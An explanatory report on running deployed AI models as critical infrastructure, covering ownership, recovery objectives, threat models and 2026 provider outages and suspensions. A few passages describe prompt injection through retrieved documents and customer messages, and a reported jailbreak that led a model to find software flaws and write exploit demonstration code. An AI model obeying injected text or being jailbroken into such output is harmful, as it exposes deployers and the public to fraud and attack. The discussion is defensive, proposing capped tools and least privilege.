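# Deployed AI models as critical infrastructure: ownership, threat models and risk assessment inside organisations

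## What it means to manage a model as infrastructure

A deployed model is an AI model in use in a real service or work process. A typical example is the model in an online shop's customer-support assistant. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant looks up the order, explains the delay and, up to a limit, pays a refund. The shop rents the model from a provider (the company that supplies a model, or hosts it for others) and pays by use. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own service. If the model stops, leaks data or acts wrongly, so does the support desk. Some organisations therefore manage their models the way they already manage cloud services and core APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another.

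The model is one part of several:

- The model itself, a large file of learned numbers (the weights) that turns input text into output text.
- The system prompt, standing instructions that the shop writes and that its software sends along with every customer's message.
- Retrieved documents, such as the returns policy, which the software searches and pastes into the input so that the model need not answer from memory.
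- Tools, the functions that the model can call: look up an order, pay a refund.
- Credentials, the keys and passwords that let the tools into the order database and the shop into the provider's service.
- An API gateway, the server that checks, routes and limits the traffic to and from the model.
- Logs of what went in, what came out and which tools ran.

All of this makes up the AI system, and much of what can go wrong with it lies outside the model. An expired key stops the assistant, just as a failure at the provider would. If the returns policy is out of date, the assistant gives wrong answers even when the model is working properly.

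ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, published an article that sorts such parts into two "planes". The AI team manages the weights, training data and model settings in one plane, and the platform and application teams manage the gateways, storage and logging in the other. In the article's example, which is close to the shop's assistant, a maker of bicycle components gives local mechanics an assistant that helps them fit and repair its parts. The division is a sensible way to assign work. According to the article, it also keeps instability in the model from spreading into business logic. That claim goes too far, because a wrong refund comes through the gateway formatted just like a right one, and only a check on its content will stop it.

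### Two senses of "critical infrastructure"

Governments use "critical infrastructure" to mean national systems such as power and water. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a news report of November 2026, describes it as the sectors vital to the US economy and security, such as banking, energy and emergency services. The US government recognised 16 such sectors in August 2026, and AI was not among them. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a campaign to add it. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a sector covering models and their weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models at scale, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead.

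Designating AI models as critical infrastructure would bring incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. The nonprofit argues for designation because so many public and private services depend on a few models that one attack could spread across several sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official whom Johnson interviewed, expects the most advanced models to be designated one day, perhaps as part of the existing IT sector. He also expects government departments to fight over who leads.

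Here, an organisation's critical infrastructure means its critical dependencies, the components whose failure stops or seriously harms a service it cannot do without. A component needs no formal designation to count. The same assistant can be critical to a shop that has closed its telephone desk but only a convenience to one that uses it after hours.

Both senses apply where the organisation is itself part of a national system. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecoms, so a power cut might disable the tool a grid operator would use to restore supply. Pendleton et al. also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which leaves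 fewer people able to step in. This matters to any deployer, because manual work is a common fallback when a model is unavailable, alongside switching to another model or a simpler function.

Pendleton and colleagues write that when a model fails at a bank, someone might get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, people might lose power and water. The contrast is fair, but the bank example is mild. *Beyond automation*, a guest column by Jaju, a consultant and so hardly a disinterested source, describes a harsher one, in which a system misclassifies transactions for a few hours and the backlogs and regulatory breaches take weeks to clear. The more important difference is who bears the loss. A shop can rank its components by its own losses and get roughly the right order, but a water company that did the same would rank its control system too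 low, because most of the harm from a failure falls on its customers.

### What organisations already do for APIs and cloud services

Organisations had routines for components of this kind long before they rented models. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out seven steps for keeping IT systems going through a disruption. An agency writes a policy, analyses the business impact, finds preventive controls, chooses recovery strategies, writes a contingency plan, rehearses it and keeps it current. The impact analysis is the most important step. Staff start from the services the organisation cannot do without and work back to everything each one needs, and when it needs it. Payroll matters at the end of the month, for example, and a shop's AI assistant perhaps matters most in the week after Christmas. The usual obstacle is that different managers look after different parts and none sees how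 they combine. The head of support may not know that the assistant and the warehouse software share one key to the order database.

An organisation records the models it finds in an inventory, which lists where each one is used, for what purpose, on which data and who owns it. Some of this work can be automated. Google Cloud, for example, offers a tool that finds the AI components in a customer's environment and checks them for vulnerabilities. But a scan of one cloud will not find a chatbot subscription that a sales team bought with a credit card, so someone still has to ask teams what they use.

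Each entry gets a tier based on how much harm its failure would do. The tier sets how strictly the organisation protects the entry and how fast it must restore it. A component takes the tier of the most important service that depends on it. For models, this means ranking each use rather than the product. The shop may use one rented model both to draft newsletters and to approve refunds, and it must then guard access to the model as carefully as the refunds require.

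Each entry also gets a named owner, a person or team responsible for it and with authority to change it or switch it off. A model may well need an engineering owner, who keeps it running, and a security owner, who decides what it may access. An on-call rota sets who responds to alarms at night. According to *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), a post by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), most firms know who calls the vendor when something breaks at 2 a.m., but AI has complicated this.

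The organisation then sets two limits on how much failure it will accept. *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest acceptable delay between a service being interrupted and being restored. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest acceptable time since the last data recovery point, in effect the last usable backup. A shop with an RPO of fifteen minutes accepts losing up to fifteen minutes of support conversations and must save them at least that often.

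The RTO limits the recovery time for each outage, so an average below the limit is not enough. If the shop sets an RTO of one hour and has outages of 10, 20 and 120 minutes, its mean recovery time is 50 minutes, but the longest outage still exceeds the RTO by an hour.

A shop that rents its model can largely control its RPO, because the data at risk (conversations, prompts, the document index) usually sit in its own storage. It has less control over its RTO, because its engineers cannot repair the provider's model. If the shop sets an RTO of one hour, it can meet that target only if the provider recovers in time or the fallback works.

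Recovery planning deals with loss whatever its cause, while a threat model sets out what the organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and what the organisation does about each. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. An asset is any valuable resource that an organisation owns, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a threat exploits the flaw to damage the asset. The shop's money is an asset, a refund tool with no upper limit is a vulnerability, and a fraudster who talks the assistant into a large refund is a threat. The paper groups the assets of a machine-learning system into five layers, from credentials, data sets and models through APIs and storage down to servers and network equipment, so a threat model that covers only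 the weights covers a small part of the system. These definitions assume an attacker, but outages and discontinued models also belong in the threat model, even though no attacker causes them.

Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. Because more than half come from papers, where an attack may have worked only in a laboratory, the list is a better guide to what is possible than to what is likely. In a risk assessment, the organisation judges how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, then decides what to fix, accept or stop. Google Cloud tells customers to rank security measures by their effect on business goals, and acknowledges that overly restrictive measures slow development. It also points out that changing an AI system can open new routes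 of attack, so an assessment made before a change may no longer be accurate.

### Dividing the work with the provider

When companies first moved to the cloud, they did not know whether they or the cloud company were responsible for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). Both were, and the industry calls this division "shared responsibility". The cloud company secures the infrastructure, the hardware and the software that splits one machine among many customers. The customer secures the data, identities, configurations and applications it puts there. The division depends on the product. According to Microsoft, a customer that runs everything on its own premises is responsible for securing the whole stack. It hands over part of that work when it rents bare servers, more when it rents a managed platform, and most when it buys a finished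 application.

For AI, Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* distinguishes three layers. The platform includes the model and its built-in filters. The application is whatever connects to the platform, with its settings, data sources and plugins. Usage covers what people type in, the rules the organisation sets for them and the oversight it keeps. In Microsoft's scheme, a customer who buys a finished product must still manage how people use it and secure the data that goes in and comes out. In the shop's case, the provider is responsible for securing the model, and the shop is responsible for the system prompt, the documents and the refund tool.

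How much more falls to the shop depends on how it runs the model. It can call the provider's API. It can use a cloud company's managed service, which hosts the model alongside the customer's other systems. Or it can run the model itself, on machines that it owns or rents, if it can get hold of the weights. Contracts alter the details, but control usually falls out like this:

| | Weights | Updates | Logs | Shutdown |
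|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Provider | Provider; customer picks among the versions on offer | Provider keeps its own; customer can record what it sent and received | Provider can end access; customer can only stop calling |
| Cloud-hosted | Cloud company or the model's developer | Cloud company and developer; customer picks among the versions on offer | Cloud company keeps platform logs; customer can usually switch on its own | Either company can withdraw the model; customer can delete its own deployment |
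| Self-hosted | Customer holds a copy | Customer | Customer | Customer, and the owner of any rented machines |

Self-hosting gives an organisation more control over its model but also more work. No model provider can cut off its access, but it also has no provider to call when something breaks. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog post by the vendor's engineers, lists the duties of a customer that runs its own model on rented servers. The customer must protect the weights and the API around them, and make sure that nobody tampered with the model before it was deployed. The cloud company is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model that the customer chose.

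### Where models strain the old practice

Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, and engineers treat any deviation as a bug. A language model may answer the same question differently on the next try. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually draws at random from the likely ones. (ISACA describes the result as the most probable output, which is not quite right: always taking the most probable piece would remove most of the variation.)

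Occasional errors are hard to catch by testing. Suppose the assistant misstates the refund period once in fifty tries, independently each time. A single test would miss the error 98% of the time. The shop would have to ask the same question about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because 0.98^150 is about 0.05. Monitoring can also miss the error, because the gateway records a successful request whether the answer was right or wrong. Uptime can therefore be 100% on a day when the assistant gives customers bad advice.

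The assistant's behaviour can also change while the shop's code stays the same. The provider may replace the model without changing its name, somebody may edit a document that the assistant retrieves, or customers may start to ask about things that nobody tested. Jaju adds that staff change prompts and safety filters without proper testing. Cloud services have always changed without their customers' involvement, but an ordinary API's documentation states what each call returns, so a customer can test against it. No document states what a model will answer to every question. Self-hosting stops the provider from replacing the model, but the documents and the customers' questions can still change. Engineers therefore have to rerun their tests on a schedule as well as when the code changes.

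Finally, models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to give one. SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But a language model receives the system prompt, the returns policy and the customer's message as a single sequence of text, and only its training makes it more likely to follow some parts than others.

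ISACA warns that prompts, retrieved data and other outside content can carry an attacker's instructions. It also recommends retrieval as a way to reduce invented answers, but every source of retrieved text is another place where an attacker might write. In the threat model, each of these sources is a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees. ISACA recommends software that inspects the model's traffic and blocks attacks. Limits on the model's tools and credentials work even when an attack goes undetected. For example, a refund tool capped at €50 cannot pay more than that, whatever the model has read. For these limits, Google Cloud recommends the long-standing rule of giving each account only the permissions its job requires.

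## Outages at model providers in 2026

The simplest way a rented model can fail is by not answering. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned errors for nearly six hours. On 3 September, Claude had trouble again, at the same time as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (still often called xAI). All customers can do beforehand is work out how long they can wait and whether a second provider would still be working. Times below are in UTC unless a city is named.

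### Claude on 2 June

Anthropic posted the first notice in its status entry, *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), at 06:04. At 06:39 it added that it had identified the issue and was implementing a fix, which took another four hours. According to *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), a copy of the entry on the monitoring site Pingoru, engineers were still working at 09:33, had a fix in place at 10:42 and closed the incident at 11:49, after 5 hours and 44 minutes. The errors affected the Claude website, the developers' console, the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the entry gives no cause for them.

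An organisation that saw "identified" on the status page at 06:39 and decided to wait would have waited all morning. Setting in advance how many minutes of errors will trigger the fallback is safer than relying on the page's wording.

It is also unclear how many models failed. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026), another monitoring site's copy, names a single Claude model, while Anthropic used "multiple models" in its title. If only one model had failed, a customer could have switched to another Claude model under the same contract and with the same key. Customers could find out only by trying the other models during the outage.

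The outage ran from just after 8 a.m. until nearly 2 p.m. in Berlin. That was 11 p.m. until nearly 5 a.m. in San Francisco, so a shop there with the same contract and software might have lost very little.

Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that during the outage developers lost their coding assistants, support bots stopped responding and data pipelines that relied on a model stalled. These effects are believable, but Thoughtworks names no affected customer, gives no figure for losses and sells the kind of engineering it recommends as a remedy.

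A customer who switched to OpenAI that morning and stayed there would have faced a second outage about 17 hours after Claude recovered. OpenAI (2026) traced this outage to a configuration change that made an internal service keep opening connections to a shared component until the component ran short of capacity. ChatGPT users could not log in, and the API slowed down. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rejected requests with error 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many. Software that handles a 429 in the usual way slows down and tries again later, but that night it should have switched provider.

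### Three services on 3 September

The September outages were shorter but affected more companies. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the first Claude errors at about 13:23 and the first Grok errors at 13:30. Claude's errors ended at 16:16, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's entry. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, citing SpaceXAI's records, reported that Grok was down for 3 hours and 37 minutes, the longest of the three. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that ChatGPT and Codex failed for some users from 14:43 and that engineers had a fix in place by 15:17. OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55.

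| | Errors (UTC) | What failed | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23–16:16 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on the website and API | Status page reports a cause found and a fix deployed |
| Grok | 13:30–17:07 | Website, API, mobile apps, Grok on X | Outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43–15:17, closed 16:55 | Both products; copies of the status entry also list login and APIs | "A routing error" |

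All three were failing at the same time for at least 34 minutes, or for 93 if OpenAI's recovery period is included. IsDown also lists several older Claude models as affected, so switching to an older one would probably not have helped.

Pulsetic and IsDown both record the OpenAI incident as "minor", although IsDown says users widely reported being unable to reach ChatGPT at all. A provider grades an incident across all of its customers, so the grade is no use to a shop whose support desk has stopped, and the shop needs its own severity scale.

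OpenAI warned that people who control Codex from a phone might need to pair the device again after the fault was fixed. The University of Iowa, by contrast, had seen no direct effect on campus users when it issued a notice about problems at Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It told users to turn to alternative tools for critical tasks, which is usually sound advice but hard to follow when the obvious alternatives are also having problems.

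### Whether the September failures had a shared cause

*Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), a newsletter article from The Business Index, claims that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed "for the same reason". That would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up. The evidence for a shared cause is much better for Claude and Grok than for ChatGPT.

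SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok users and to its unnamed "compute partners" (Engadget, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of those partners. It rents the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Grok and Anthropic's Claude began to fail within seven minutes of each other. Claude users received error 529, "overloaded", as would be expected if many machines had suddenly gone offline.

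A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, perhaps likely, but unconfirmed. Claude also returned 529 errors on 2 June, so those errors are weak evidence that Memphis was involved. The two services may not have been in the same building. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian report drawing on Bloomberg, places Grok on the newer Colossus 2 and 3, more than ten miles from Colossus 1. Sites that far apart might still share a network or a power supply. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and when Engadget published its report, the company had not said whether Memphis was involved.

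There is less evidence about what caused ChatGPT's outage. Its errors began 80 minutes after Claude's, and no published evidence ties OpenAI to Memphis. Users saw error 404 ("not found"), which fits misrouted requests better than overloaded machines. Some users on X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Such a surge could have made a routing fault worse. OpenAI reported that on 14 July a routing change had sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few servers and overloaded them. But nobody has published traffic figures for 3 September that would test the users' explanation.

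A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list suggests that shared computing capacity caused the outages, partly because the companies had released so few details. Companies are often slow to explain outages, so the lack of detail is weak evidence for this. CircleID is right that the available information does not establish a shared cloud or network failure.

According to OpenAI, a cloud supplier caused its outage on 23 July. The supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended a routine job to network equipment and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. ChatGPT, Codex and the API began to fail at 14:44. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and service first recovered at 18:16. Then the supplier's automatic defences against DDoS attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) dropped traffic in other regions, causing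 a second wave of errors. Service fully recovered at 21:26, almost seven hours after the outage began. Other providers that relied on the same region might have failed at the same time.

Two more of OpenAI's July outages began with maintenance at a supplier. OpenAI reported that the maintenance on 19 July left a database with too little capacity. The maintenance on 21 July stopped people from logging in, but OpenAI found no direct effect on API completions, so an online shop's API calls would have kept working while its office staff could not log in to ChatGPT. The outage on 25 July, like the one on 14 July, came from a configuration update by OpenAI itself, and none of these five July incidents began in a model.

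Customers can ask a provider which clouds and regions it runs on, but the answer may soon be out of date. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its income by renting computing power to those two companies, which compete with each other and with Grok. An organisation that uses both Claude and Gemini as protection against outages may therefore depend on SpaceX for both.

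### How much a second provider helps

The effect of a shared cause can be calculated. The figures here are illustrative, because providers' published availability does not show what one customer will experience. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) includes a warning about this, because the company averages availability across all subscription levels, models and error types.

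A provider that is up 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours).

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that take down both. With *u* for the fraction of time that each is down and *s* for the shared part, both are down for a fraction

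*su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)²

of the year. The first term is the shared downtime, 4.38 hours. The second is the chance overlap of what remains, about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, some 21 times the figure for independent providers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part, so a third provider with the same weakness would barely help.

A partial list of Claude's incidents suggests that 99.5% is not an unfairly low starting figure. The list includes the outages of 2 June and 3 September and five other incidents. IsDown recorded 3.2 hours of errors on 5 June. Anthropic logged 57 minutes on 7 June, from first notice to resolution, and 21 minutes on 11 June. Pulsetic recorded 7 hours and 8 minutes of degraded performance on 5 August, and 2 hours and 46 minutes of errors on 24 August. The seven incidents add up to about 23 hours in 94 days, or 1% of the time. This is not an uptime figure,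 because the list leaves incidents out and many requests still get through during "elevated errors".

The outages of 3 September also fit poorly with the assumption that providers fail independently. Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours and 46 minutes, more than twelve times the expected yearly overlap of 13 minutes. If each provider were up only 99% of the time, the expected overlap would be about 53 minutes a year, and the outages would have used up about three years of it. With several pairs of providers, the chance that some pair overlaps is also higher. The overlap could therefore still be chance, but an organisation would be unwise to plan on only 13 minutes a year.

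If the switch fails to move traffic in one outage out of ten, about four of the shop's 44 hours of downtime return. If the gateway that does the switching is up 99.95% of the time, it adds 4.4 hours a year, roughly as much as the shared causes do.

### Ranking three uses

Whether any of this is worth paying for depends on what work stops when the model is unavailable. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* quotes Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, on the "minimum viable company", the set of assets and services that must be restored before a business can operate. An experimental chatbot for staff is outside that set, a model inside a core customer workflow may well be in it, and a coding assistant is harder to classify.

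The first example, with invented numbers, is the shop's support assistant. It handles 120 customers an hour, and the staff on shift can handle 30. If the model stops and nobody gives up waiting, the queue grows by 90 an hour. The shop will accept a queue that the same staff could clear in three hours, which is 90 customers. The queue reaches that length after one hour, so the recovery time objective is one hour. An outage as long as Claude's on 2 June would leave 516 people waiting, or about 17 hours' work for the staff.

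Losing the coding assistant does the shop less harm. If twenty developers each work a fifth more slowly for 5 hours and 44 minutes, the shop loses about 23 hours of work, much of which it can make up later. Thoughtworks suggests that a team whose output halves without its assistant may have gaps in its documentation and onboarding. If the shop's output halved, it would lose about 57 hours, and customers might not notice. An objective of one working day seems reasonable.

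| Use | What stops | When it hurts | Fallback | Tier (1 is strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental internal chatbot | A convenience for staff | After days, if at all | Ordinary search, or a colleague | 3: wait for the provider |
| Coding assistant | Some of the developers' speed | After about a working day | Write code by hand, or do other work first | 2: a second tool, switched by hand |
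| Support assistant | Answers and refunds to customers | Within about an hour | Second model, then web forms, then staff | 1: a rehearsed fallback that starts within minutes |

Five of the seven Claude incidents lasted more than an hour, so a support assistant without a fallback could have missed its objective five times in about three months. None lasted eight hours, so the coding assistant would have met its objective every time without a second provider.

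Two things could move the coding assistant to a higher tier. If the night shift relies on it to diagnose faults in the payment system, that use belongs in the payment system's tier. The assistant may also be an agent, an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools with little or no human approval of each step. Users lose a conversation when a chatbot goes offline, but The Next Web (2026) warns that the effects of losing an agent in the middle of a task spread through the workflows it was managing. An agent that stops halfway through a database change can leave the database unusable until somebody finishes or undoes the change by hand.

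Tiers also change with the calendar. The shop might rank its assistant in tier 1 for the week after Christmas and in tier 2 in February, when the staff can keep up. (A bank would have less freedom here, because its regulators have tests of their own for what counts as critical.)

### The case against a high tier

Thoughtworks calls generative AI critical infrastructure and a tier-1 dependency. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI is still usually an accelerator rather than a core component of an application. He therefore argues that an organisation should first restore its critical services to a stable state after a disaster.

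He is right about the internal chatbot, and mostly right about the coding assistant. He also has a point about the support assistant, because it cannot look up an order until the order database is running. If a fire takes out both, the shop should restore the database first. A high tier also costs money, because somebody has to build and rehearse a fallback for each use in tier 1. A company that puts every model there will probably end up with many fallbacks that nobody has tried.

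But an accelerator can become a core component as the business grows. When the shop introduced its assistant, perhaps 40 customers an hour wrote in and the staff could answer 30, so service without the model was a bit slow. Now 120 write in and the same staff can still answer only 30. The model is still an accelerator in the sense that it does nothing people could not do, but the support desk no longer works without it. The head of support can test this by switching the assistant off for an hour on a quiet day and watching the queue.

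Yu says that organisations planning to rely deeply on AI have few options for keeping it available, and that they should consider using several models with a way to switch between them.

### What switching costs

A second model needs its own prompt, because wording tuned to one model may work badly on another. It also needs its own tests, and Thoughtworks likewise says that a customer must keep evaluating every model it might use. The shop needed about 150 runs to catch a one-in-fifty error with one model, so it needs about 300 with two, and it must repeat them whenever the returns policy changes.

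Even when both models pass, their outputs differ. The second model might interpret "unused" in the returns policy more loosely and approve refunds that the first would refuse. Customers who compared their outcomes would have a fair complaint. The cap in the refund tool would at least limit the losses.

Conversations are also hard to move to another model. Yu told ITPro that, as far as he knows, an organisation cannot simply transfer login credentials or the state of an existing conversation. An organisation that stores its own transcripts can send the text to the second model, but files held by the first provider and any record of a tool call still in progress do not transfer. If the first model paid a refund just before it failed, the second may pay it again. To prevent that, the refund tool should keep its own list of what it has paid.

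Using the same model from a different host, as Thoughtworks suggests, would avoid much of this work. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, lists three routes to Claude: Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The shop could keep its prompt and most of its tests. The status entry for 2 June lists only Anthropic's own products. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the other two routes were working, because they belong to other companies. The shop would still have to test each route. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and it wrote the postmortem because changes to its infrastructure had affected the quality of the model's answers while the service stayed up. A second host may also not help if the provider decides to withdraw the model.

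For many services, the best fallback doesn't use a model. Thoughtworks recommends ordinary keyword search when an AI search fails, with a brief notice that some features are offline. The shop could show a page where customers enter an order number to see where their parcel is. This would answer the most common question without any retuning, and staff could spend their time on refunds.

Automatic switching usually means sending all traffic through one gateway, which attracts attackers because it holds keys for every provider and handles both customers' messages and the model's answers. An attacker who breaks in can copy the messages, run up bills on several accounts or change the answers, and one who crashes the gateway cuts the shop off from all its models. If the gateway is a package that the shop downloads from a public repository, an attacker could get in through a tampered update. The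 gateway therefore belongs in the same tier as the highest-tier system that relies on it, and needs its own security owner. The shop can reduce the risk by reviewing updates before installing them, setting a spending limit on each key and keeping a tested way to call one provider directly.

Whichever fallback it uses, the shop has to decide when normal service is back. Because a model's answers vary, Yu advises checking its outputs after a recovery. The checks need to be stricter after an attack, as Thiemann warns that the latest backup may contain data the attacker poisoned. These checks count towards the recovery time. If they take twenty minutes, a shop with a one-hour recovery objective has forty minutes left for everything else.

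## When a provider withdraws or changes a model

The outages described so far all ended within a day, and customers got the same model back without doing anything. A provider may also deliberately withdraw a model, for weeks or permanently, or change it while keeping the old name. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it in June 2026 because of a US government order. In August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the code editor Cursor because it did not trust Cursor's new owner. OpenAI also retires old models on a published schedule.

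### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The order reached Anthropic at 21:21 UTC on Friday 12 June, late in the evening for its European customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive, issued on national security grounds, that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), citing the think tank CSIS, adds that foreign users would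 have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

Anthropic cut off all users of both models because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) lists the Claude website, the API and partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock among the routes that closed. Customers who had arranged a second host for Fable 5 therefore lost access too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

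The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Whoever was right, neither a good contract nor close monitoring of the model would have given a customer any warning.

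Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own products. Anthropic promised only to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry as quickly as possible, so customers of those hosts waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

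The restored service also differed from the one withdrawn. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A team that used Fable 5 to fix bugs might therefore get some of its answers from a different model than in early June, and would need to test both.

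### What 18 days does to a fallback

Few organisations can have put Fable 5 into a critical service within three days, so the suspension probably disrupted few important services. Suspending a model that customers had used for a year would have been much worse. Staff can cover for a support assistant during a six-hour interruption by working late one evening, but they can't do that for eighteen days, so the fallback for a long suspension has to be good enough to become the normal service.

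Suppose the shop had moved its support assistant from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on 10 June. If it had kept the old prompt and tests, it could have switched back to Opus 4.8 within minutes. If it had deleted them and needed two eight-hour working days to rebuild them, the queue would have grown by 90 customers an hour, to 1,440. The shop can avoid this by keeping the old configuration working for as long as the provider offers the old model. It could also wait a month before using any new model in tier 1, though its assistant would be slightly worse during that month.

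Going back to an older Claude model works only if the problem is confined to the new one. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic itself a supply chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge paused the designation, but News Anyway reported in July that the lawsuit was still going on. An organisation that sells to the US government would have to ask whether such a label could force it to drop a provider altogether.

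A second American provider offers less protection than it seems to, because the same government can restrict both companies. Its decisions are therefore a possible common-cause failure. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complied with a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, in late June, to a small group of trusted partners. The request applied to a new model, so existing customers lost nothing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration "a fragile truce".

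Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If governments adopted such a scale, customers might have some idea of which findings could lead to a suspension. The scale is still a proposal by companies that sell models, and it does not bind any government.

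*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls may be worthwhile for a bank or defence supplier that already holds nationality records. An online shop would have to collect sensitive data about all its customers to prepare for a rare event, and a working fallback would protect the shop better.

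### A supplier's quarrel with Cursor

Many organisations use a model without a contract with its provider. Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor were in this position when SpaceX completed its purchase of the editor on 14 August.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it meant to stop supplying Cursor with its models, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the customer. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and withheld future models in the meantime. Cursor could have picked an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will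 pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December the companies announced an agreement to keep OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add the newer GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

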